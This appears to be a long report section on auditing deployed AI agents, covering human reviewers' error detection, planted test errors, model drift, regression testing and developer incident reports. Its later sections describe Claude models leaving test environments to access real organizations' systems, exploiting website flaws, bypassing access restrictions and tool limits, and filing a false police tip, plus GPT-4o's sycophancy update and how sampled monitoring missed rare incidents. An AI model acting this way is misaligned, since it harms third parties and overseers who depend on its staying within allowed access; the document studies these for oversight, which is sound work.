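People who review code can also be confident and wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent. The agent's code contained 71 defects that the supplied tests did not catch, and participants found and fixed 28 of them (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the failures for which participants rated their confidence that the code was correct, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5.

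Better programmers found more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Having staff who have used agents for years may therefore be a poor reason to relax supervision. Time spent was a better sign of careful review than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of the overreaching ones. They may have been happy to allow some of those they let through, so the figure does not measure attention alone.

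The problems were much more common in these three experiments than in Anthropic's:

| Study | How common the problems were | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | One per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | One task in three | 39% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | Half of all requests | 45% |
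| Hossain and colleagues, request with full log | Half of all requests | 68% |

The study with the rarest problems had the lowest detection rate, as the low-prevalence effect would predict. The studies' tasks differ too much for this comparison to prove the effect, but a retailer should not assume that its supervisor will catch 60 per cent of wrong refunds when only one refund in a thousand is wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most controlled research on AI oversight uses artificial checking tasks, so detection rates at work could be higher or lower.

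### Planting errors

An organization can measure how many errors a supervisor catches by planting wrong refunds among the real ones. Doing this regularly may also improve the supervisor's attention, because errors become less rare. If the supervisor reads 200 refunds a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, a real error turns up about once a week. Adding ten planted errors a day would raise the share of wrong refunds to about 5 per cent and give the supervisor about 5 per cent more to read. The payment system would have to block the planted refunds even if the supervisor approved them.

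Airports already plant false targets by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In laboratory searches, Wolfe's group found that short periods of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. None of the experiments on AI agents described here tested whether planting errors would reduce misses.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that any benefit may be brief. Participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects on tasks straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to plant errors often instead of running one large drill a year. The simulator experiment suggests also varying how often errors are planted, so that the supervisor doesn't settle into a routine.

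Feedback may help too. Participants in the coding study fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier code had done. Practice could explain some of this improvement, because the study had no comparison group that went without feedback.

### Changing who reviews, and when

Jin and Lee used their model to simulate assigning inspectors at random. The share of visits made by an inspector new to the restaurant would have risen from 27 per cent to more than 80 per cent, and inspectors would have reported 11 to 18 per cent more violations, depending on the type. Florida did not try this, and constant rotation would make inspectors travel more and know each restaurant less well.

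That loss could matter more for AI agents. A restaurant inspector works through a standard list of 55 items, whereas an auditor may need days to learn how an agent's tools and permissions fit together. The retailer's audit firm could keep one experienced auditor on the team and replace the others each time, which would bring in new people without losing everything the team had learned. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI audits.

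How strict auditors are may matter more than whether they are new to what they inspect. In the Florida simulation, making every inspector as strict as the strictest one produced an increase in reported violations 12 to 17 times as large as random assignment did. Training might not make every inspector that strict, and not every extra violation would be important, but the result suggests that rotating lenient auditors would help much less than holding all auditors to a demanding standard.

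A cheaper option is to reschedule the reviews. The retailer could have its supervisor review the largest refunds first each day and limit how many are reviewed in one sitting. The results from food inspectors and Anthropic's testers support this, although neither study tested a limit.

### Asking for approval less often

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve too many actions stop checking them closely. An obvious response is to ask only about the actions that matter. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of proposed plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so people seem to engage more with larger decisions. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

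Yan's experiment tested the idea more directly. In one condition, a model approved the routine ones among 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that went too far. Users blocked 54 per cent of those 7, while people who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent. Fewer and more relevant requests therefore saved effort without improving detection. The results might differ in a longer session, where fatigue has time to build up.

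A third group wrote rules in advance for when the agent could act, had to ask or must never act. They blocked only 40 per cent of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the agent asked about. Letting the retailer's staff set their own approval rules could make them feel in control without protecting customers any better.

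The content of approval requests may matter more than their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

Rearranging the information can help, but less reliably than adding what is missing. Hossain and colleagues gave one group the same facts as the full log, with a sentence stating the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed action. Unsafe approvals fell from 33 to 24 per cent, though with 20 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a clearer display of an agent's work on 12 people.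 The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

The evidence best supports the retailer using an automated check that blocks clearly improper refunds and refers a few large or unusual ones to a person, with the customer's history and the relevant rule on the same screen. The retailer should also test the check with planted refunds, because staff will come to trust it just as they came to trust the agent.

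## How deployed models and agents change after approval

Planted refunds measure how well people and automated checks catch the errors the agent makes now. By next month the agent may make different errors because its model, instructions or customers have changed. How soon testers should check it again depends on how often such changes happen and whether the retailer would notice them.

### Where drift comes from

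| Source of change | Example at the retailer | What the retailer can see |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Customers start sending photographs of damaged goods | The new requests, if it keeps logs |
| A changed relation between inputs and correct answers | Fraudsters copy the wording of genuine claims, so the same words are now less often true | Nothing unusual until staff investigate some of the refunds |
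| Provider updates | The developer replaces the model behind the agent | A new version name or a release note, if the developer issues one |
| Changes to the agent's prompts, tools, memory or permissions | An employee raises the refund limit | Almost everything, if it records its own changes |

Data drift is a change in the inputs, and concept drift is a change in what counts as the right answer. Concept drift is harder to detect because the inputs look the same as before.

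How much the retailer knows about provider updates depends partly on how it connects to the model. Providers often offer a dated version, which is supposed to stay the same, and an alias, a name that they can reassign to a newer model. Google's documentation states that its auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable Gemini model, and Anthropic's aliases also change over time, according to *Silent Updates* (2026). A retailer that uses an alias in effect accepts every future update in advance, while one that uses a dated version can usually test a replacement before switching.

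*Silent Updates* also found that six of nine providers publish safety comparisons between versions, so the retailer can often read how a new model did on the developer's own tests. But those tests do not cover the retailer's refund policy, and the paper argues that providers do not firmly link the published results to the model a customer gets.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) describe the same difficulty at banks, where a provider can update a model outside the bank's change controls, so the approval no longer covers the model in use. They propose software that regularly checks with the provider which version is running and compares a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions with the approved one. At the retailer, this would expose an employee who quietly rewrote the refund rules, but not a developer that changed the model's behaviour without changing its name.

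### The record for predictive models

Researchers have studied drift for longest in predictive models, which estimate a number or a probability instead of writing text. In 2022 Daniel Vela and colleagues trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data without retraining. Performance degraded in 91 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset. That figure does not measure how much harm the degradation did, and the models ran on historical data rather than in real use. Models trained on the same data also degraded differently, so a model's age alone is a poor guide to when it needs a new test.

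The best-known hospital case is a model that the software company Epic sold to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 study at the University of Michigan's hospital found that the model missed 67 per cent of patients who developed sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. This result mainly shows that a model can perform poorly at a new site from the start, although it is often cited as drift. Another study that year came closer to measuring drift. It found that the model's daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43 per cent when covid arrived, even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients.

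Some models hold up well by some measures. Sharon Davis and colleagues reported in 2017 that models predicting kidney injury at US veterans' hospitals ranked patients by risk about equally well for nine years. But as kidney injury became less common, the models increasingly overestimated each patient's risk. A hospital that used the ranking to choose whom to see first would have had little reason to retrain the model. One that treated everybody above a fixed risk would have treated too many patients. Inputs can also change without much effect on performance. In a 2024 study of chest X-rays by Ali Kore and colleagues, statistical tests detected the arrival of covid in the images even though the model's overall performance barely changed.

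More recent work examines general-purpose language models that people use for prediction and advice. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models the same task over 18 months, predicting an electrical property of materials, and found substantial instability in all of them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compared the safety of 14,420 real health conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan across the models that handled them, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Newer models handled later conversations, so the study cannot fully separate a change in the model from a change in what people asked.

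The retailer would have the same trouble if it relied only on its refund logs. If wrong refunds rose in December, the cause could be an update or the Christmas rush. Running the same test claims every month would help tell the two causes apart, because the claims wouldn't change when the agent did.

### When changed behaviour is not lost ability

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that could run directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites this drop as evidence of the risk from updates.

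The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The June version of GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as pasted, and the test did not check whether the code itself was correct. In another test, GPT-4 had to say whether numbers were prime, but at first all the numbers were primes. The model usually answered yes in March and no in June, so its score fell sharply even though it may have been guessing both times.

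This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but it is less reassuring to a company that has built something on the model. If the retailer's payment software accepts only a bare instruction and the agent starts adding formatting marks, refunds will stop, however capable the new model is.

Some changes are also noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version twice, and that its answers differed 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in another. A tester needs such a figure before attributing changed answers to an update.

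### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

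The update then got through several kinds of review:

- The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial.

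OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI took about three days to recognize the problem and about five to remove it completely.

User approval was a poor test of the update because the fault was pleasing users too much. A refund agent with the same fault would score well on customer satisfaction while giving away money. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a business watching for announcements would have had no warning.

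### Faults outside the model

A model's behaviour can also change when its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. In 2025 three faults in Anthropic's systems for serving Claude made some of its answers worse, while customers were still using the same model name. Chishti and colleagues report that one fault sent up to 16 per cent of requests to the wrong place, and another inserted stray characters into answers.

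The faults date from August. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that by 12 September the company had found the causes and deployed a mitigation for each, and that it closed the incident on 17 September. Finding and mitigating the faults therefore took between two and six weeks.

Partial faults like these are easy to miss in a spot check. If the routing fault hit 16 per cent of requests at random, the chance that none of a customer's five test requests was misrouted would have been 42 per cent (0.84⁵). A single poor answer among the five would have looked like ordinary variation.

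Three further changes in spring 2026 affected Claude Code and related products. This time the faults were in the software that turns the model into an agent, and customers who connected to the model directly were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the history of each change.

Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning because the agent sometimes thought for so long that it appeared frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour away, but a bug deleted it on every later turn as well. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to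 catch the bug. In a third change, engineers told Claude to keep its messages short. Weeks of testing showed no harm, but one test in a broader set run later showed a 3 per cent drop.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April | 5 days |
| Claude Code, less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
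| Claude Code, shorter messages | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Detecting the problem took only part of the 34 days, since Anthropic heard complaints soon after the release and first tried making the setting easier to change. But Anthropic found early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the faults. It credits users who sent specific examples with making the fixes possible. The retailer's customers would help less, since few would report an overpayment.

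Calendar audits would probably have missed all four. A quarterly audit on a random date has about a 37 per cent chance of falling within a given 34-day period and a 4 per cent chance for a four-day one. For a yearly audit, the chances are 9 and 1 per cent. So for faults that somebody else finds within days, the retailer's move to yearly audits would matter little, and frequent automated tests would matter far more. But the retailer cannot assume that every fault will be this brief. Companies can publish histories only of the faults they found, and an unnoticed fault will last until an audit or a serious loss exposes it.

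### Whether newer versions are safer

Updates can improve or reduce safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models that could control a robot caring for patients. Newer models broke safety rules less often, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violations. The decrease was consistent for Claude and GPT models but less so for Gemini and Qwen. A retailer that refused every update could therefore end up with a less safe agent than one that accepted them.

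An average trend is a poor guide to how the next update will change a particular model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether agents break rules to reach a goal. Violations became less common in five families and more common in four. The largest increases, for Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9 points), were too large to attribute to chance.

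Results can also differ by type of attack. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight model releases in two phases. Between the phases, attacks that included images became 18 per cent more successful against GPT models, while text-only attacks became 4 per cent less successful. If the retailer tested only written claims, it could approve a version that had become easier to fool with a doctored photograph.

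OpenAI's own repeated tests show how uneven monthly changes can be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of responses that did not break its policies, on prompts chosen to be difficult:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 91.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
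| Self-harm, in simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, for teenagers | 70.5% | 75.6% | 72.5% | 86.5% |

The violation rate in the simulated self-harm conversations rose from 3.3 per cent in June to 9.9 per cent in August. OpenAI called this decrease in safety statistically significant, unlike the one for extremism. It still released the model, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. The decision may have been reasonable, since the simulated users were deliberately adversarial, but a trial with real users had also looked good before the GPT-4o release.

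The same model name can refer to different versions. After the August release, ChatGPT used the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's programming product still used the July version. An audit report that gave only the model's name would not identify which version the auditor had tested.

How often researchers test also affects what they find. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) looked at the gap between how often models write working code and how often that code is secure. For three Chinese families of models, comparing only the oldest and newest versions would show the gap narrowing, even though it was wider in the versions in between. A retailer audited only in January could get good results two years in a row despite problems during the summer.

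### Changes behind a fixed name

A few studies have reported changes in the behavior of dated model versions, which are meant to stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o version dated August 2024 to evaluate an agent, and measured how strongly the model's judgements influenced the agent's preferences. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that the only plausible explanation is an unannounced update to the model. The difference is too large to be chance, but OpenAI has not confirmed an update, and a fault in the test software could also produce exactly zero every time.

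*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a smaller change in Claude. The study used a model identifier for which Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration, yet between June and August the model began refusing two veterinary questions. A safety filter outside the model might explain the refusals without Anthropic having broken its promise, but the effect would be the same for a company whose customers ask those questions.

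Larger changes are possible when a provider can switch a model name to an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 under such a name twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

These reports come from researchers who noticed something odd, so we can't tell from them how common silent changes are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides a better estimate. Before a language model writes each word or part of a word, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and some providers let customers see these probabilities. A slight change to the model or its serving software usually shifts them. For more than four months, the researchers requested one word or word fragment every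 hour from 189 model services run by ten providers and looked for sudden shifts in the probabilities.

The study detected 37 changes. If it monitored every service for the whole period, that is at most about 0.6 changes per service a year, so most services stayed stable throughout. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies therefore host. On this evidence, a retailer that rents such a model from a hosting company should not expect it to be more stable than a developer's own service.

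The earlier example of a best audit interval assumed 12 provider updates a year. That is plausible for a retailer using an alias, but probably far too many for one that has fixed a dated version. Fixing the version is therefore one of the few things a retailer can do that would justify testing less often, until the developer retires that version.

The hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices used in the paper, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. It can show that something changed but not whether the change matters, so the retailer would use it to decide when to run a full test. It also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that other methods can use eight questions to identify, with over 95 per cent accuracy, which of 42 model versions is answering. But recognizing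 that a provider has swapped models is easier than detecting a small change within the same model.

### How agents lose their instructions

An agent can also drift during a single long task, even when nobody has updated anything. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a task exceeds that limit, the agent's software often replaces the earlier steps with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule against refunding gift cards, the agent may start refunding them. Models can also give less weight to early instructions even when those instructions are still in the text they receive.

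In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues simulated conversations in which users revealed what they wanted a little at a time. The 15 models tested did 39 per cent worse on average than when they received all the details at once, mainly because they became less consistent, not because they lacked the ability. The same year, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue another, with better results. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a novel, but every model drifted to some extent. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the rates are out of date, but the test methods are still useful.

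Claude Code's deleted reasoning is a real example of such a loss, and it occurred only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. An auditor who opened a new session for each test would have missed it. The retailer's testers should therefore submit some fraudulent claims late in long conversations and some after a pause.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, try to detect when information has been lost, using only the conversation itself. They measure how much each message helps to predict the next one. This measure fell by 87 to 92 per cent when they swapped real messages for ones from elsewhere in the same conversation, so it can distinguish a connected exchange from a scrambled one. But none of their conversations contained a known example of the kind of fault they hope to find, and they did not measure false alarms or delays.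 A retailer could not yet rely on the method to notice a missing refund rule.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that drift reduces the share of tasks that teams of agents complete successfully from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent, a relative fall of 42 per cent. This is the most dramatic figure on agent drift, but it comes from 847 simulated workflows rather than deployed agents, and it depends on assumptions about how agents behave.

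Rath sorted workflows into drifting and stable ones using a stability score that includes errors and how often people had to step in, then reported that the drifting ones had lower success and needed more human intervention. Some of that difference follows from how the groups were defined, so the comparison would be difficult to interpret even with real agents. In the simulation, reminding agents of good examples from their early work also reduced drift by 70 per cent. That is worth trying on real agents, but neither this result nor the comparison is a reason to choose a particular audit interval.

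### Testing for changes between versions

Regression testing means running the same tests before and after a change to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. One simple measure sorts each result into a type, such as paying a claim, refusing it or referring it to a person. If g_t(x) is the type of result that version t gives for test request x, the measure is:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

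In words, D is the probability that a randomly chosen test request gets a different type of result from the next version. Testers estimate it by dividing the number of changed results by the number of requests. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 invented claims through the old and new versions of its agent:

| Old version's result | New version pays | New version refuses | New version refers to a person | Total |
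|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 570 | 20 | 10 | 600 |
| Refused | 20 | 275 | 5 | 300 |
| Referred to a person | 10 | 5 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two versions gave different results on 70 of the 1,000 claims, so D is 7 per cent. A manager who looked only at the totals would miss this, because both versions pay 600 claims, refuse 300 and refer 100. The retailer should look first at the 30 claims that the old version refused or referred and the new one pays.

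Before drawing any conclusion, the retailer should run the old version twice and compare the results. If 2.8 per cent of results change between the two runs, as in one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the update has probably had a real effect. If 7 per cent change, the new version may be no different from the old one. The retailer has to do this while the old version is still available, or keep enough repeated results from it.

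D has several blind spots:

- It treats every change alike. Some of the 70 may be corrections, and a wrong $20 refund counts as much as a wrong $5,000 one.
- It ignores changes within a type. If the agent pays $500 instead of $50, the result is still a payment.
- It looks only at how a task ends. An agent could reach the same decision after reading another customer's private messages.
- It covers only the requests in the test set. If a new weakness affects one claim in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 claims has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it.
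- It says nothing about errors that both versions make, or about new kinds of fraud that neither has met.

Small changes can also add up. If each monthly update changed 2 per cent of results and none changed back, about 22 per cent would differ after a year (1 − 0.98¹²), even though no single update looked alarming. The remedy, as with a gradually loosened refund standard, is to compare each new version with the originally approved one as well as the previous one.

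*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) shows why the retailer needs its own tests. The study used language models to judge whether documents answered a search query. When the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the newer model lost 4.8 per cent of cases with one set of instructions and 11.5 per cent with another. The developer cannot run this comparison for the retailer without the retailer's instructions.

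Chishti and colleagues suggest grouping the tests by risk and setting a pass mark for each group, so that better writing cannot make up for worse security. If a new version fails any group, the company reviews it before using it. They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Functions for databases and logins stayed stable, while tasks that required strictly formatted output changed more. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The trial was small and done by hand, and the researchers acknowledge setting their pass marks by intuition.

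The pass mark should depend on how serious a failure would be. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) separates failures that can reasonably be priced, such as a refund issued in error, from severe harms, such as disclosing sensitive personal data. It weighs priced failures against the agent's benefits but sets a fixed limit on the probability of severe ones. Under this approach, the retailer might accept a version that made a few more $20 mistakes because it resolved many more complaints, but it would reject one more likely to reveal addresses, whatever else had improved.

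Some changes come without notice, so testing only when the developer announces an update is not enough. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend running regression tests continuously and call this the only reliable defence against silent degradation. Pinning a dated version of the model is also a defence, and they work for a technology consultancy, which gains if companies buy more testing. But past faults at OpenAI and Anthropic support the recommendation to test continuously.

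### Whether mature organizations drift less

A mature retailer's agent should drift less where the retailer controls the change. If the retailer records every edit to the agent's instructions and tests it before release, fewer harmful edits will reach customers. It can also postpone the provider's updates by staying on a fixed model version. It can do much less about new kinds of customers or fraud, so its advantage there is noticing them sooner.

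Nobody appears to have compared rates of drift at mature and immature organizations. The detailed histories come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more testing staff than any retailer, and both still released harmful changes. Expertise therefore does not prevent drift, though these cases don't show whether less expert companies have more of it. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions more broadly, release risky changes more gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers. An auditor could treat such measures as evidence of maturity once later faults proved rarer or shorter.

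Noticing faults sooner reduces harm, but whether it justifies fewer audits depends on the share of faults the organization would find quickly without an auditor. Suppose quarterly audits are right for a retailer that finds no faults itself. By the square-root rule, the best interval between audits rises from 91 days to about 129 if the retailer quickly finds half the faults, and to 182 if it quickly finds three quarters. It would have to find about 94 per cent quickly to justify yearly audits.

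An auditor could estimate this share by planting faults in the agent, much like planting refunds in the review queue. The auditor would secretly send some of the test traffic to an altered agent, with payments blocked, and time how long staff take to notice. The altered agent might lack a refund rule, be more eager to please, or forget instructions after a pause. The result would apply only to changes similar to those planted, so the auditor would need to keep inventing new ones.

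## Incident reports from AI developers with established safety programmes

Developers' incident reports record how long real problems lasted, whereas planted faults show only how quickly staff notice the kinds of problem an auditor thought of. These developers have far larger safety teams than any retailer. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left test environments and entered other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic also published a timeline of its cases, which shows what its checks missed and what eventually exposed the problem.

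### Agents that left test environments

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic then checked its own security tests for similar incidents. On 23 July its staff began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

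In the tests, the models were told to attack fictional targets on a network that was supposed to have no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests, the network was still connected, and neither company knew. Anthropic tried to contact the three victims on 27 July, and the two it reached that day had not noticed anything.

Finding the incidents took about a day once someone looked. Until then, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of records afterwards. The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, and sampling is a poor way to find events that rare. A random 1 per cent of runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six, and an auditor who read 1,000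 runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of them. The retailer's auditor would do better to search all the agent's logs automatically, then read whatever the search flagged.

Anthropic's full search in July missed a fourth break-in, which dated from January. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, in a batch that the July search had left out. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026, the company then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious as the first four. Repeating the July search every month would probably not have exposed the January incident, because each search would have left out the same batch.

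Anthropic began its first search after another company's disclosure, and found the gap in that search while preparing for an outside investigator. Its routine checks found none of the four incidents. This is evidence for keeping outside checks even where the internal safety team is large. It is also a reason for the retailer to include serious incidents at similar companies among its event triggers, since a fault in one company's agent may exist in another's.

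The same history also reflects well on Anthropic, which began searching two days after OpenAI's disclosure, told the victims what had happened and published the results. Its record shows more incidents than it would have if the company had never searched.

### What a large safety effort left out

In early April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Also in April, it stopped changing its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for repair. These measures would have given an assessor good reason to rate Anthropic's maturity highly that spring.

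But Anthropic acknowledges that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where the break-ins happened. The retailer could have a similar gap if it supervised its public agent closely while a contractor tested a new version on real customer accounts. An auditor should therefore ask which uses of the agent the safety programme does not cover.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe either. It had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the rules, so running the old tests more often would not have exposed the problem. In simulations of this kind that Anthropic built later, Claude Mythos 5, which was involved in one of the incidents, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

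Anthropic's first explanation was also incomplete. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing their task and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. An auditor who closed the case in July after confirming that the network was sealed would have left these faults in the models uncorrected.

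These findings apply only loosely to agents in ordinary use. In the tests, the models were told to attack something, and Anthropic had removed safeguards that its public models have. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one public model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in detail.

### The October 2026 report

Anthropic's next report is more relevant to the retailer, because the cases it describes in detail arose from everyday tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

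- Claude exploited a basic flaw in a website's software to run commands on its server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web tool.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. A refund agent with the same tendency might get around a $200 limit by splitting a $500 refund into three payments. A test that checked only whether the limit blocked a single large payment would miss this.

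The review behind the report grew in stages, according to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Staff began in July with security tests that should have had no internet access, then checked tests that were deliberately given access. They found nothing else as serious as the summer's break-ins, so they searched for milder cases. They are now examining lower-risk records, employees' own use of Claude and training environments with internet access. So the list of cases will probably grow even if Claude's behaviour does not get worse.

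Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than the break-ins. As far as it knows, no case involved customer data or its internal systems. Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies, so it briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders would find it hard to check its judgement of the impact.

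Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*) until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures work. This protects other people's websites, but web searching is difficult to imitate offline, and most of the cases came from tests on the live internet. Park says Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, which helps to reveal rare behaviour. Without live access, Anthropic may learn less about how its agents behave on real websites before customers use them there.

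### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and that nobody forwarded it to the police.

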